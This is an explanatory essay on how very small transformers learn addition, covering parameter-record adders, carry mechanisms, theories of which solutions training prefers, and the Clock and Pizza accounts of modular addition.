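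Zarechnev also chose training examples to help the network learn. Long carry chains are rare, so he made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries. His previous recipe used 30% and removed these examples whenever accuracy on single digits passed 90%. Accuracy then fell, the program brought the examples back, and the cycle repeated. The new recipe lowers the share on a fixed schedule regardless of accuracy, reaching zero at step 45,000 for the 67-parameter network. Training also starts with short numbers.

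The new recipe succeeded on all three seeds. At the old success rate of about one in ten, that would happen about once in a thousand attempts, so the recipe (or the one parameter removed at the same time) almost certainly helped. But Zarechnev's description of this as 100% of seeds is too strong, because a true rate of 40% would still produce three successes out of three about 6% of the time. All three runs used 74 parameters. The repository lists one successful seed each for the 67- and 57-parameter networks, so the success rate at the smallest size is unknown.

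### A circle that never closes

In the 57-parameter network, digit $d$ lies at angle $\alpha+d\delta$ on a circle of radius $A=11.07$, with $\delta=7.7°$. Nine such steps make up the 69.3-degree arc described earlier.

The interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains how the previous version uses such an arc. Attention gives the two matching digits about half its weight each, which averages their vectors. For digits $a$ and $b$, the average lies at

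$$\text{angle } \alpha+\frac{(a+b)\,\delta}{2},\qquad \text{distance from the centre } A\cos\frac{(a-b)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The average's angle depends only on the sum of the two digits. Its distance from the origin depends on the difference between them, but varies only slightly. The distance is proportional to the cosine of half the angle between the digits, which never falls below 0.82 because even 0 and 9 are only 69.3 degrees apart. As the sum goes from 0 to 18, the average therefore moves steadily along an approximate arc.

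Averaging would fail on a closed circle with steps of 36 degrees, because digits five apart would lie opposite each other. Both 0 + 5 and 2 + 7 would average to the centre, so the network couldn't tell a sum of 5 from a sum of 9. Adding on a closed circle requires the products of sines and cosines given earlier, but the network doesn't need them on the arc because the arc is almost straight.

The network also has to detect carries. One way is to draw a line from the centre through the middle of the arc and measure how far the average falls to one side of it. This distance is

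$$A\cos\frac{(a-b)\,\delta}{2}\,\sin\frac{(a+b-9)\,\delta}{2}.$$

| Digits | Sum | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 8 | −0.74 |
| 0 + 8 | 8 | −0.64 |
| 4 + 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 + 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 + 9 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 5 + 5 | 10 | 0.74 |

Sums that always carry fall on one side of the line, sums that never carry fall on the other, and a sum of 9, which carries only if the place below does, falls exactly on it. This ignores the rescaling and the matrices between the digit vectors and the hidden layer, so the real network's numbers will differ. The interactive page describes a similar arrangement, in which the vertical coordinate tracks the sum and the two hidden units detect the carry by pushing in opposite directions. Zarechnev found that one hidden unit wasn't enough. The hand-coded adders with two "hinges" also use a pair of units for this step. The trained and hand-set designs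 therefore agree here, though a network this small has few other ways to build a threshold.

Zarechnev chose the circular form of this bent number line, but at 75 parameters he had allowed an ellipse, and training made its two axes equal to within half a percent. This shows that a circle suited the network when the digits had to lie on an ellipse, but not that training would put ten freely movable points on an arc. The designer of the 62-parameter entry also imposed an arc, so the two networks aren't independent discoveries of it. The same designer's 83-parameter adder lists no such formula, so plotting its ten digit vectors would better test whether training produces an arc.

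### Does the limit change the mechanism?

The 67- and 57-parameter networks have nearly the same design. The main difference is that the smaller one has to reuse its output matrix to write back the hidden layer's result. Zarechnev argues that this forced training into a qualitatively different solution, citing the five factors by which each network rescales its activations.

| Network | Digit, first coordinate | Digit, second coordinate | Place, circle | Place, circle | Place, height |
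|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 parameters | 0.40 | 6.57 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 4.98 |
| 57 parameters | 3.64 | 3.38 | 3.18 | 3.57 | 14.92 |

The larger network shrinks one digit coordinate and magnifies the other. The smaller one scales both digit coordinates alike and magnifies the height of the helix. These scaling factors are weak evidence on their own, because the matrices that read an activation can partly cancel its factor, as $M^{-1}$ cancelled $M$ in the earlier example. The two networks also came from different seeds, so several of each would need to be trained to show whether the difference comes from the parameter limit or the seed.

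A change in how the network handles carries would be better evidence. According to the write-up, the 57-parameter network uses a new mechanism, passing carries along through the answer digits it has already written. Elsewhere the write-up says that a one-layer network can't do this because those digits don't exist yet, so it must look ahead at the inputs. That is wrong if the network writes the lowest digit first, because every lower answer digit is then already available. An easy way to find out which networks use these digits is to replace a finished one with a wrong one and see whether the next digit changes, but the write-up gives no result from such a test.

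Zarechnev's record of failed attempts shows that several constraints ruined the network at 170 parameters, when it had six activations per position, but did no harm once it had five activations.

| Constraint | At 170 parameters | At 74 parameters and below |
|---|---|---|
| Same rescaling factors in all three places | Fails (61.5%) | Works |
| Attention output as a column times a row | Fails (0.08%) | Works |
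| No biases in the hidden layer | Doesn't converge | Works |
| One matrix for attention's content and the output | Fails (94% error) | Works |

The three sets of rescaling factors differed in the network with six activations but were identical in the one with five. So the smaller network probably isn't just the larger one with unused parts removed, which matters for anyone hoping to learn about large networks from small ones.

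The two columns differ in more than size, though. Zarechnev also went from two attention heads to one, replaced the table of digit vectors with a formula and, by the 74-parameter network, had adopted the new training recipe. Some of the failures may also have been due to chance. If only one seed in ten succeeds, three trial runs will all fail 73% of the time, even if the constraint is harmless.

### How large is the gap between trained and hand-coded adders?

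Zarechnev estimates that a trained adder needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-coded one, based on counts of 57 and 40. He attributes the difference to gradient descent having to find the solution rather than starting with it.

How much larger the trained network is depends almost entirely on which hand-coded adder it is compared with. Zarechnev's 57 parameters are 1.6 times Litzenberger's 36, 5.7 times the leader's ten, and 11.4 times Ganesan's five. A smaller hand-coded adder raises the ratio even though training hasn't changed. The 57 also reflects more than training, because Zarechnev knew a good deal about the solution in advance and built it into the network.

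A fairer comparison would keep the architecture fixed and measure how much larger the network must be before training succeeds. The closest example is *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, in which Liu worked out a design by hand and then trained a larger network of the same type. Liu replaced attention with a short convolution, which applies the same weights to every group of three neighbouring places, so the network wouldn't qualify for the AdderBoard. It also takes digits as plain numbers, so it doesn't have to learn that 7 lies between 6 and 8.

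In the hand design, the three weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. Suppose the digits in one place sum to 6, those in the place below to 9, and those below that to 12. The convolution gives 6 + 0.9 + 0.12 = 7.02, and the whole-number part, 7, is the correct digit with the carry included. Three ReLU units can then extract the digit, and two more can compute the carry. The design fails if the carry starts further down. If the sums are 6, 9, 9 and 12, the convolution covers only the first three and gives 6.99, so the network outputs 6 instead of 7.

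Liu puts the accuracy of this design at 99.5%, which would pass the contest's threshold, but that figure appears to be the accuracy per digit. In a ten-digit sum the error can occur in eight places, so about 3.5% of whole answers would be wrong, and the design would need a wider convolution to pass.

The small version needs roughly ten parameters, whereas the network that Liu managed to train has 181. Liu says the small version is hard to train because weights of such different sizes are difficult to learn, and because a ReLU unit can "die", meaning that it outputs zero for every input and stops learning. The first convolution in the 181-parameter network still learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, with nearly equal weights for the two digits in each place. At least in this first step, the larger network used the same method as the small version, despite having about 18 times as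 many parameters.

Litzenberger built this same weighting by powers of ten into his adder, but Liu's version covers only three places at a time and so needs far less precision. Training can apparently find an approximate version of an esoteric design if the architecture makes it easy enough to learn.

### Ordinary transformers that add

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, examined a small transformer that was trained on addition, but not to set a size record. It has one layer and three attention heads. They found that it handles each digit of the answer in a separate, parallel stream, with somewhat different methods for different places. It gets about 1% of five-digit sums wrong, mostly because it can pass a carry across two places but not three.

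Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, moved to two layers. Their networks write the highest digit first, so they have to work out every carry before writing anything. Each pair of digits falls into one of three classes: a sum of 10 or more definitely carries, a sum of 8 or less doesn't, and a sum of 9 might. The network then settles the uncertain cases by working up from the lowest place. For 47,285 + 52,716:

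| Place | Digits | Sum | First classification | After working up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5 + 6 | 11 | Carry | Carry |
| Tens | 8 + 1 | 9 | Uncertain | Carry |
| Hundreds | 2 + 7 | 9 | Uncertain | Carry |
| Thousands | 7 + 2 | 9 | Uncertain | Carry |
| Ten-thousands | 4 + 5 | 9 | Uncertain | Carry |

The first digit of the answer is therefore 1, and the total is 100,001. The network calculates the carry into every other place in the same way.

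To test this account, Quirke and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time (an attention head or a feed-forward layer at a particular position) with its average over many sums, then checked which answer digits went wrong. Their network for five-digit addition relied on 36 of roughly 140 components, so it had plenty of spare capacity.

Quirke and colleagues trained 15 two-layer networks for numbers of 5 to 15 digits and found the same algorithm in all of them, though the layouts differed. Four six-digit networks, from three seeds, used between 28 and 35 attention heads, counting a head once for every position where it mattered. The shared algorithm is much better evidence of recurrence than exists for any AdderBoard entry. However, they searched each network for a list of subtasks they had drawn up beforehand, so a network that did those subtasks and also used a second method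 would have passed.

Like Zarechnev's, these networks work place by place and handle the carry separately. They carry differently, but the order of the digits is enough to explain that. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) offers a closer comparison because its small transformer adds four-digit numbers and writes the lowest digit first, as Zarechnev's does. For each answer digit, the transformer attends to the matching input digits and, less strongly, to the ones before them, where a carry would come from.

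Training also follows a similar course. In Zarechnev's runs, the network first gets 50–70% of single digits right but almost every whole answer wrong. Then, within a few thousand steps, it gets most whole answers right. He calls the first stage memorisation and the jump grokking. But 57 parameters can't store many ten-digit sums, so the early progress must come mostly from rules that also work on new sums. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* found the same kind of jump, and before it, the network had learned the highest digit of the answer, the overflow. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a related pattern in transformers that add four numbers. With each seed tried, they learned the higher digits before the lower ones, even when they wrote the lowest digit first.

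The small and larger networks may differ most clearly in how they add two digits. Quirke and colleagues describe this step as a mapping from 100 digit pairs to ten results, which suggests a look-up table. Zarechnev's network has only two hidden units, too few for such a table, so it has to use the order of the digits along the arc. This use of order could well be an artefact of the size limit. However, Quirke and colleagues studied which component does which subtask, not how the network arranges the digits internally, so their networks may contain a number line too.

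### Are trained adders more distributed and more robust?

Nobody seems to have measured how widely trained and hand-coded adders spread their computation, or how robust they are. People who discuss the AdderBoard often say that trained adders spread their computation more widely and that this makes them more robust.

The claim about distribution is doubtful for the smallest networks. Zarechnev's trained adder and the ten-parameter hand-coded adder both represent ten digits in two dimensions, so all the digits share the same two activations. The evidence for distribution is better in the larger networks. In one of those studied by Quirke and colleagues, two attention heads together add each pair of digits. But no one has made the comparison that matters, with a hand-coded network of similar size.

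The hand-coded adders do better than the trained ones on the contest's own test. All 21 have a listed accuracy of 100% (about 100% in one case), compared with 8 of the 19 trained adders. This is weak evidence about robustness, because a designer can keep correcting a hand-coded network until it makes no mistakes.

Precision is more relevant. None of the trained entries lists double precision. In the arc calculation above, sums of 9 and 10 are at least 0.64 apart and the digit vectors have length 11, so the carry step could tolerate an error of about 3% of that length. Litzenberger's adder tolerates far less, but it is unusual among hand-coded adders. Those that work column by column probably tolerate errors about as well as Zarechnev's, in which case the difference comes from the algorithm and not from training. The code for these networks is public, so applying the rounding test described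 earlier to both groups could settle this.

Robustness could also mean coping with unfamiliar kinds of input. In an experiment in MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a small transformer is trained to add in several number bases and then tested on a new one. It can still sum a column, but its threshold for carrying doesn't transfer to the new base. Zarechnev's network would also have trouble with longer numbers, because it has positions for only ten input places.

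## What theory says training prefers

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same data perfectly, so the training error can't explain why training ends at one mechanism and not another. Theorists have tried to explain this by the size of the weights, the effect of noise, the number of weight settings that give the same behaviour, and the length of a network's description. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether training reaches the smallest solution.

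Most of the theory concerns networks with more parameters than their task needs. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory of training is emerging, but they expect it to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases. Those cases would include most of the AdderBoard, so the results below are a better guide to ordinary training than to size-limited training.

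### Small weights favour more than one circle

Addition modulo 53 is a good test case because a network can do it with one circle or as many as 26. On circle $k$, the number $n$ sits at $kn/53$ of a full turn. Circles $k$ and $53-k$ are mirror images, so only 26 are different. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, calls the circles modes and works out how strongly a network should use each one to keep its weights small.

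A candidate answer's score is the sum of cosines described earlier, with the cosine for mode $k$ multiplied by the mode's strength, $\alpha_k$. For the correct answer every cosine is 1, so its score is the sum of all the strengths. An answer that is off by one scores less, and mode $k$ contributes $\alpha_k\psi_k$ to the gap, where $\psi_k=1-\cos(2\pi k/53)$. Schiffman requires this gap, the margin, to be at least $\delta$ and minimises the sum of squared strengths, which stands in for the sum of squared weights:

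$$\min\sum_k\alpha_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\alpha_k\psi_k\ge\delta.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\psi_k\Big)^2\le\sum_k\alpha_k^2\,\sum_k\psi_k^2,$$

so the sum of squared strengths is at least $\delta^2/\sum\psi_k^2$. It reaches this minimum only if the strengths are proportional to the $\psi_k$. Every $\psi_k$ is positive, so the cheapest solution uses every mode. For modulus 53, $\sum\psi_k^2$ is 39.75 and the minimum is about $0.025\,\delta^2$. The best single mode, $k=26$, costs about $0.25\,\delta^2$, or ten times as much. The weights (1, 1) had a smaller sum of squares than (2, 0) for the same reason.

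This margin is a simplification because it considers only wrong answers that are off by one, whereas the correct answer has to outscore all 52 wrong answers. Suppose it must outscore each by at least $d$. On any single circle, some wrong answer is one fifty-third of a turn from the correct one and scores only 0.007 times the mode's strength lower. The strength therefore has to be about $142\,d$, which gives a cost of about $20{,}300\,d^2$.

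If all 26 modes have equal strength, every wrong answer trails by 26.5 times that strength, because the 26 cosines for a wrong answer always add up to $-\tfrac12$. The cost is $26d^2/26.5^2$, or about $0.037\,d^2$. Spreading the strength is thus more than 500,000 times cheaper than using one mode, not just ten times. (The unequal strengths in Schiffman's solution would still give correct answers, but the lead over the other 50 wrong answers would be only two-thirds of $\delta$.)

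The choice of margin matters even more if the penalty is on the absolute values of the strengths instead of their squares. The penalty is then smallest with all the strength in mode 26 if the correct answer must outscore only the off-by-one answers, but again with equal strength in every mode if it must outscore all 52 wrong answers. Equal use is best in the second case because a unit of strength adds the same average lead over the wrong answers in any mode, and only equal use makes the lead over each wrong answer the same.

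### How the penalty depends on the architecture

Schiffman's sum of squares assumes that doubling the weights doubles a mode's strength. But in most networks, several layers of weights multiply one another, so doubling every weight in a network with one hidden ReLU layer quadruples its output. Weight decay then penalises a mode in proportion to its strength, like the absolute-value penalty. If the hidden units square their inputs instead, the output grows eightfold, and the penalty is proportional to the 2/3 power of the strength. The table shows the size of each penalty when the correct answer scores 1 higher than every wrong answer, if each mode uses the same number of neurons.

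| Modes, used equally | Strength of each | Sum of squares | Sum of strengths | Sum of strengths to the power 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 142 | 20,300 | 142 | 27.3 |
| 1 and 8 | 2.58 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 3.76 |
| 1, 4 and 16 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.84 |
| All 26 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.98 | 2.93 |

A single circle is by far the worst choice in every column. It has the fewest modes, but it needs large weights to separate answers that lie close together. It is less clear whether training should use all 26 modes, because in the last column three well-chosen modes do slightly better than all 26.

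Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove a result that corresponds to the "sum of strengths" column. Their networks have one hidden layer of units that square their inputs, and the margin takes every wrong answer into account. They measure a network's size by adding the cubes of the lengths of its neurons' weight vectors, a sum that grows at the same rate as the output as the weights are scaled up. If a network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the largest possible margin for its size, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency is used by at least one neuron.

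The theorem describes the best solution as the penalty approaches zero, and it assumes that the training data include every pair of numbers. It doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches that solution, but in experiments with this penalty, Morwani and colleagues found that trained networks approached the predicted margin and used all the frequencies. They chose the cubic measure because it makes the proof work. Ordinary weight decay on the same network would correspond to the last column instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also found that the average margin increased with the number of frequencies learned in networks with one hidden layer.

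These results need wide networks. For modulus 53, the width $4(p-1)$ is 208 neurons. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of several numbers, and its sufficient width for adding four numbers modulo 47 is 2,944 neurons. Neither figure is claimed to be the minimum, so fewer neurons might be enough. But a network with a handful of neurons can't hold every frequency, even if a penalty on its weights would favour doing so. Size-limited training may therefore produce a different solution from ordinary training, even with the same task, optimiser and penalty.

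Schiffman's argument relies on two more assumptions. The first is that the modes occupy nearly separate sets of weights, since overlap reduces the benefit of having many. The second is that once the network has fitted its training data, its updates average out to zero apart from weight decay, which Schiffman's optimizer, AdamW, applies separately. Schiffman's transformers accumulated modes under continued weight decay, as the theory predicts, and stopped when weight decay was switched off.

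The theory also predicts that if weight decay strengthens all the modes together, the margin will grow faster when there are more of them, so networks will grok sooner with a larger modulus. In transformers trained with moduli from 31 to 101, the delay before grokking closely followed the predicted curve. With moduli of 17, 13 and 11, the networks didn't grok within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also brings more training examples, so Schiffman gave networks with modulus 31 extra examples by other means. Their delays differed from the prediction for modulus 31 by no more than about a third, which suggests that the modulus matters more than the amount of data.

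### The same function with different insides

Weight norm is also connected to fragility. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and the correct output is twice the input. The weights $(0.1, 20)$ and $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ both achieve this exactly. If random noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each weight, the expected squared error in the product is about $\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. This is $400\,\sigma^2$ for the first pair and $4\,\sigma^2$ for the second, so the pair with the smaller sum of squares is less fragile.

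*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) extends this to two-layer linear networks of any size, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$. The paper divides the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four regions, some nested inside others.

| Region | What is as small as possible | Hidden representation | Advantage |
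|---|---|---|---|
| General | Only the training error | Almost arbitrary | None guaranteed |
| Least-squares | The combined map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary | Least affected by noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and output weights | Similarities fixed by the data | Least affected by noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight norm | Both sets of weights | Similarities fixed by the data | Also least affected by noise in the inputs |

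"Similarities" here means how closely the hidden activations for one input match those for another. The last two regions generally have different patterns of similarity, but the patterns are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first two regions allow so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could arrange a network's hidden representations into the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data.

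Low error on new data doesn't determine a network's hidden representations either. Some of the solutions that do best on a second dataset still have almost arbitrary ones, so two networks can generalise equally well even if their hidden representations have little in common.

The minimum-weight-norm solutions bear directly on the difference between small and distributed. Braun and colleagues show that they all have the form

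$$W_1=R\sqrt{S}\,V^{T},\qquad W_2=U\sqrt{S}\,R^{T}.$$

The data determine $U$, $S$ and $V$, while $R$ can be any matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. If the task needs three dimensions and the network has 100 hidden neurons, one choice of $R$ uses three neurons and leaves 97 unused. Another spreads the same three dimensions over all 100. Both give the same outputs, similarities and sum of squared weights. So in a linear network, minimizing the weight norm keeps down the number of dimensions but not the number of neurons. This freedom to choose $R$ mostly disappears in a ReLU network, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating the hidden activations would change the output.

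Braun and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks by experiment. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered them in ways that leave the output unchanged. For example, they added neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, or split a neuron into two copies with half the outgoing weight each. Noise in the weights harmed the altered networks more than the originals, though the harm was smaller in networks with split neurons because the copies' errors partly averaged out.

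The analysis describes the solutions that exist regardless of training method, but it doesn't prove which ones gradient descent reaches. Weight decay is a reason to expect training to end in the region where the weight norm is smallest. If it does, ordinary training selects against fragile solutions, at least in these simple networks. Fragility is one of the marks of an esoteric solution.

### Solutions that occupy more space

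Guess and Check draws a network's weights at random until the network fits the training data, using no gradient or penalty. It should mostly find functions that a large share of weight settings implement. According to the volume hypothesis, functions that generalise well occupy far more of the space of weights than those that don't, which would explain much of gradient descent's success. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes early experiments in which Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

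Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a version of this. They assume that a narrow network, the "teacher", produces the correct yes-or-no labels. They draw every weight of a wider network of the same depth, the "student", independently from $Q$ possible values, including zero, and ask how often a random student computes exactly the teacher's function.

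A student can reproduce the teacher's function by copying the teacher into some of its neurons and setting the outgoing weights of all its other neurons to zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then be anything. With one hidden layer, no biases, $d_0$ inputs, $d^*$ teacher neurons and $d$ student neurons, this fixes $d_0d^*+d$ of the student's weights.

Take ten inputs, a student with 100 hidden neurons, and 16 possible values for each weight. The student has 1,100 weights.

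| Neurons in the teacher | Weights the copy fixes | Free weights | Settings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 970 | $16^{970}$ |
| 50 | 600 | 500 | $16^{500}$ |

By this count, the three-neuron function has $16^{470}$ times as many settings, even though the student's width is the same in both cases. Drawing every weight uniformly therefore makes some functions far more likely than others.

The number of training examples needed for good generalisation depends mainly on the fixed weights. For the three-neuron teacher, the bound guarantees an error below 5% with 95% probability given about 7,400 examples. A standard bound based on all 1,100 weights would require about 61,000.

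However, the proof supports a preference for simple functions, not for small mechanisms. The 970 free weights are the incoming weights of 97 neurons that have no effect on the output. In a typical student from this group, most of those weights aren't zero, so the unused neurons respond to the inputs in random ways. Only one in $16^{970}$ of these students is the sparse version of the same function, with all 970 weights set to zero.

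A student also doesn't need to contain a copy of the teacher. The copies give a lower limit on how many settings compute the function, and other settings may compute it differently. The theorem guarantees only that most networks that fit the data have a low error on new data, so a typical student might contain no trace of the three-neuron design.

Volume and weight decay also favour different networks. Neurons with zero outgoing weights add a great deal of volume, but they are the same kind of neuron that made Braun and colleagues' networks more fragile. Weight decay shrinks their incoming weights towards zero because the training error doesn't depend on those weights. Ordinary training with weight decay should therefore produce fewer unused neurons than Guess and Check.

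The volume argument also applies to exact constants. A constant that must be correct to one part in a billion, like the attention slope in Litzenberger's adder, takes about 30 bits to specify. This reduces the solution's volume by about as much as specifying seven or eight of the four-bit weights in the example. A network with very few parameters can therefore be harder to find at random than a larger one whose weights can be approximate. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect training to miss an esoteric solution, if training behaves like random sampling.

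Researchers still disagree about whether volume predicts what gradient descent learns. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices has to reproduce partly known data. They proved that Guess and Check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, generalises better as layers are added but worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent can do better with wide matrices. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that earlier experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. In networks with binary weights, they found that gradient learning's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore be a good guide when data is ample but a poorer one when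 it is scarce.

### Training for the shortest description

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) explicitly aimed for small networks. They scored each network by $|G|+|D:G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of bits needed to describe the network and $|D:G|$ is the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. A large network that memorises the data has a small $|D:G|$ but a large $|G|$.

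Each part adds to the number of bits needed to describe the network. A ReLU adds 4 bits, and a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, adds 8. Weights are written as fractions, so 2/5 adds fewer bits than 3,141/10,000.

This score changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm that made random changes to 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations and kept the better ones. The changes could add or remove neurons and connections as well as adjust weights.

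Most of the tasks involved counting. In one, each sequence had some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the network had to predict the next symbol. The longest training sequences had 22 of each, and the tests went up to 1,023. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent, with and without penalties on the weights, and reported the configuration that did best on the test.

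| Task | Training examples | Accuracy, shortest description | Accuracy, best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 500 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Equal numbers of a, b, c and d | 100 | 68.6% | 99.8% |
| Equal numbers of a, b, c and d | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Addition | 400 | 100% | 79.4% |

A network could match the 99.8% in the first row without counting anything. If it always predicted another b after the first one, it would be wrong only at the end of each sequence, which gives a score of about 99.8% for sequences of these lengths. The network with the shortest description does count, and it is simple enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it works for sequences of any length. They give such proofs for six tasks, including addition. But the second row shows that a network with a short description can still fail when there are too few examples.

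The two groups of networks differ in their objective, in their search method and in the components available to them, since gradient descent can't make use of a step function. The results therefore show that short, exact solutions exist and that a search can find them, but not that gradient descent fails only because it has the wrong objective.

Training with weight decay, though, would move away from a perfect solution even if it started there. The training error is at its minimum at that point, so its gradient is zero. But the gradient of the penalty, $2\lambda w$ for a weight $w$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, is zero only if the weight is zero. A penalty on absolute values has the same effect.

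Even a tiny move may matter on long sequences. Suppose a network counts by multiplying its running total by 1 and adding 1 at each step. If weight decay reduces the multiplier to 0.999, the total after 22 steps is 21.8, which still rounds to the right number, but after 1,000 steps it is only 632. How far the multiplier moves depends on the strength of the penalty and on how steeply the training error rises, but a change this small barely raises the error on short training sequences. Under Lan and colleagues' score, the multiplier would stay at 1, because the fraction 1/1 has a shorter description than 999/1,000.

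## What independent training runs have in common

Theory can predict which solutions training should favour, but experiments are needed to show which ones it reaches. Researchers usually give many networks the same ordinary training from different seeds and look for features that the trained networks share. A feature that appears in every run must come from something the runs have in common, which could be the task, the architecture or the training recipe, whereas a feature of a single run may be an accident of its starting weights.

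Most of this work uses modular addition. The task is small enough to test a network on every possible input (3,481 pairs for modulus 59), and a network can solve it in more than one way.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition once it has learned to handle unseen cases. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, their networks placed each number on several circles, using three to eight frequencies, and added the angles. This method is now known as the Clock.

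With modulus 12, the numbers sit 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face. To add 5 and 9, the network has to add 150 and 270 degrees. This takes the products of cosines and sines described earlier:

$$\cos(150°+270°)=(-0.87)(0)-(0.5)(-1)=0.5$$

$$\sin(150°+270°)=(0.5)(0)+(-0.87)(-1)=0.87$$

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention layer and supported their account by removing parts of the network.

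Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, described a second method, the Pizza. It starts with the same circles but simply averages the two points, which takes no multiplication. The average lies halfway between the two numbers, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart they are. Here are four sums whose answer is 2:

| Sum | Clock: angle | Pizza: angle of the average | Pizza: distance from the centre |
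|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 60° | None | 0 |

The averages for one answer all lie on a line through the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the disc. Doubling the angle merges the slices. For example, 30 degrees doubles to 60, and 210 degrees doubles to 420, which is also 60 degrees on the circle. A later layer can do this with absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, as in Litzenberger's adder.

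The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, as 4 and 10 are on a clock face. Using more circles can solve this. With modulus 59, the numbers 0 and 29 are almost opposite on the first circle, and their average is only 0.03 from the centre, but they are neighbours on a circle with twice the frequency, where their average is 0.999 from the centre.

Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder also averages points, but it has only one circle for its digits, so it has to keep them on a short arc. A larger network can spread the digits around a full circle and use other circles for the cases the first one misses, so the size limit appears to change the shape of the curve.

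### Are they really two mechanisms?

Zhong and colleagues used a transformer with a setting that runs from uniform attention, which always weights the two numbers equally, to ordinary learned attention. They concluded that uniform attention leads to the Pizza and learned attention to the Clock, and that some networks contain both. They used two measures to tell the methods apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares the effect on an answer's score of small changes to the first number's vector and to the second's. If the network only ever uses the sum of the two vectors, the effects are identical and the measure is 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other.
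- **Distance irrelevance** is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are, as in the Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of transformer use essentially the same mechanism. They trained 703 networks of each of four types and studied all the neurons with the same frequency together. Before the ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron has the value

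$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R),$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, and the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which positions the neuron responds to most. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

Every such neuron, whatever its phase, depends only on twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, so even a thousand of them would occupy only two dimensions. If the phases are independent, the neurons occupy four dimensions and represent the two numbers separately, with each pair a point on the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives a Clock, which would need neurons that respond directly to $\theta_a+\theta_b$.

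In both kinds of transformer, most neurons had nearly equal phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. In the group of neurons they examined in each network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The result from the Clock network is good evidence against a pure Clock, because that network was supposed to have one.

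But the two kinds of transformer aren't identical. In the paper's appendix, gradient symmetricity still separates them as groups, by a margin the paper calls "very strong", though it can't classify every individual network. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also contain a term that depends directly on $a+b$, as in a Clock. The evidence fits a mechanism that is mostly Pizza, with a small Clock-like part where learned attention allows it.

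The paper's broader claim is that all four types of network compute the same map from two circles to one. That claim is less informative because the map is modular addition written in angles, so any network that puts the numbers on circles and gets the right answer could fit it.

### How many circles recur?

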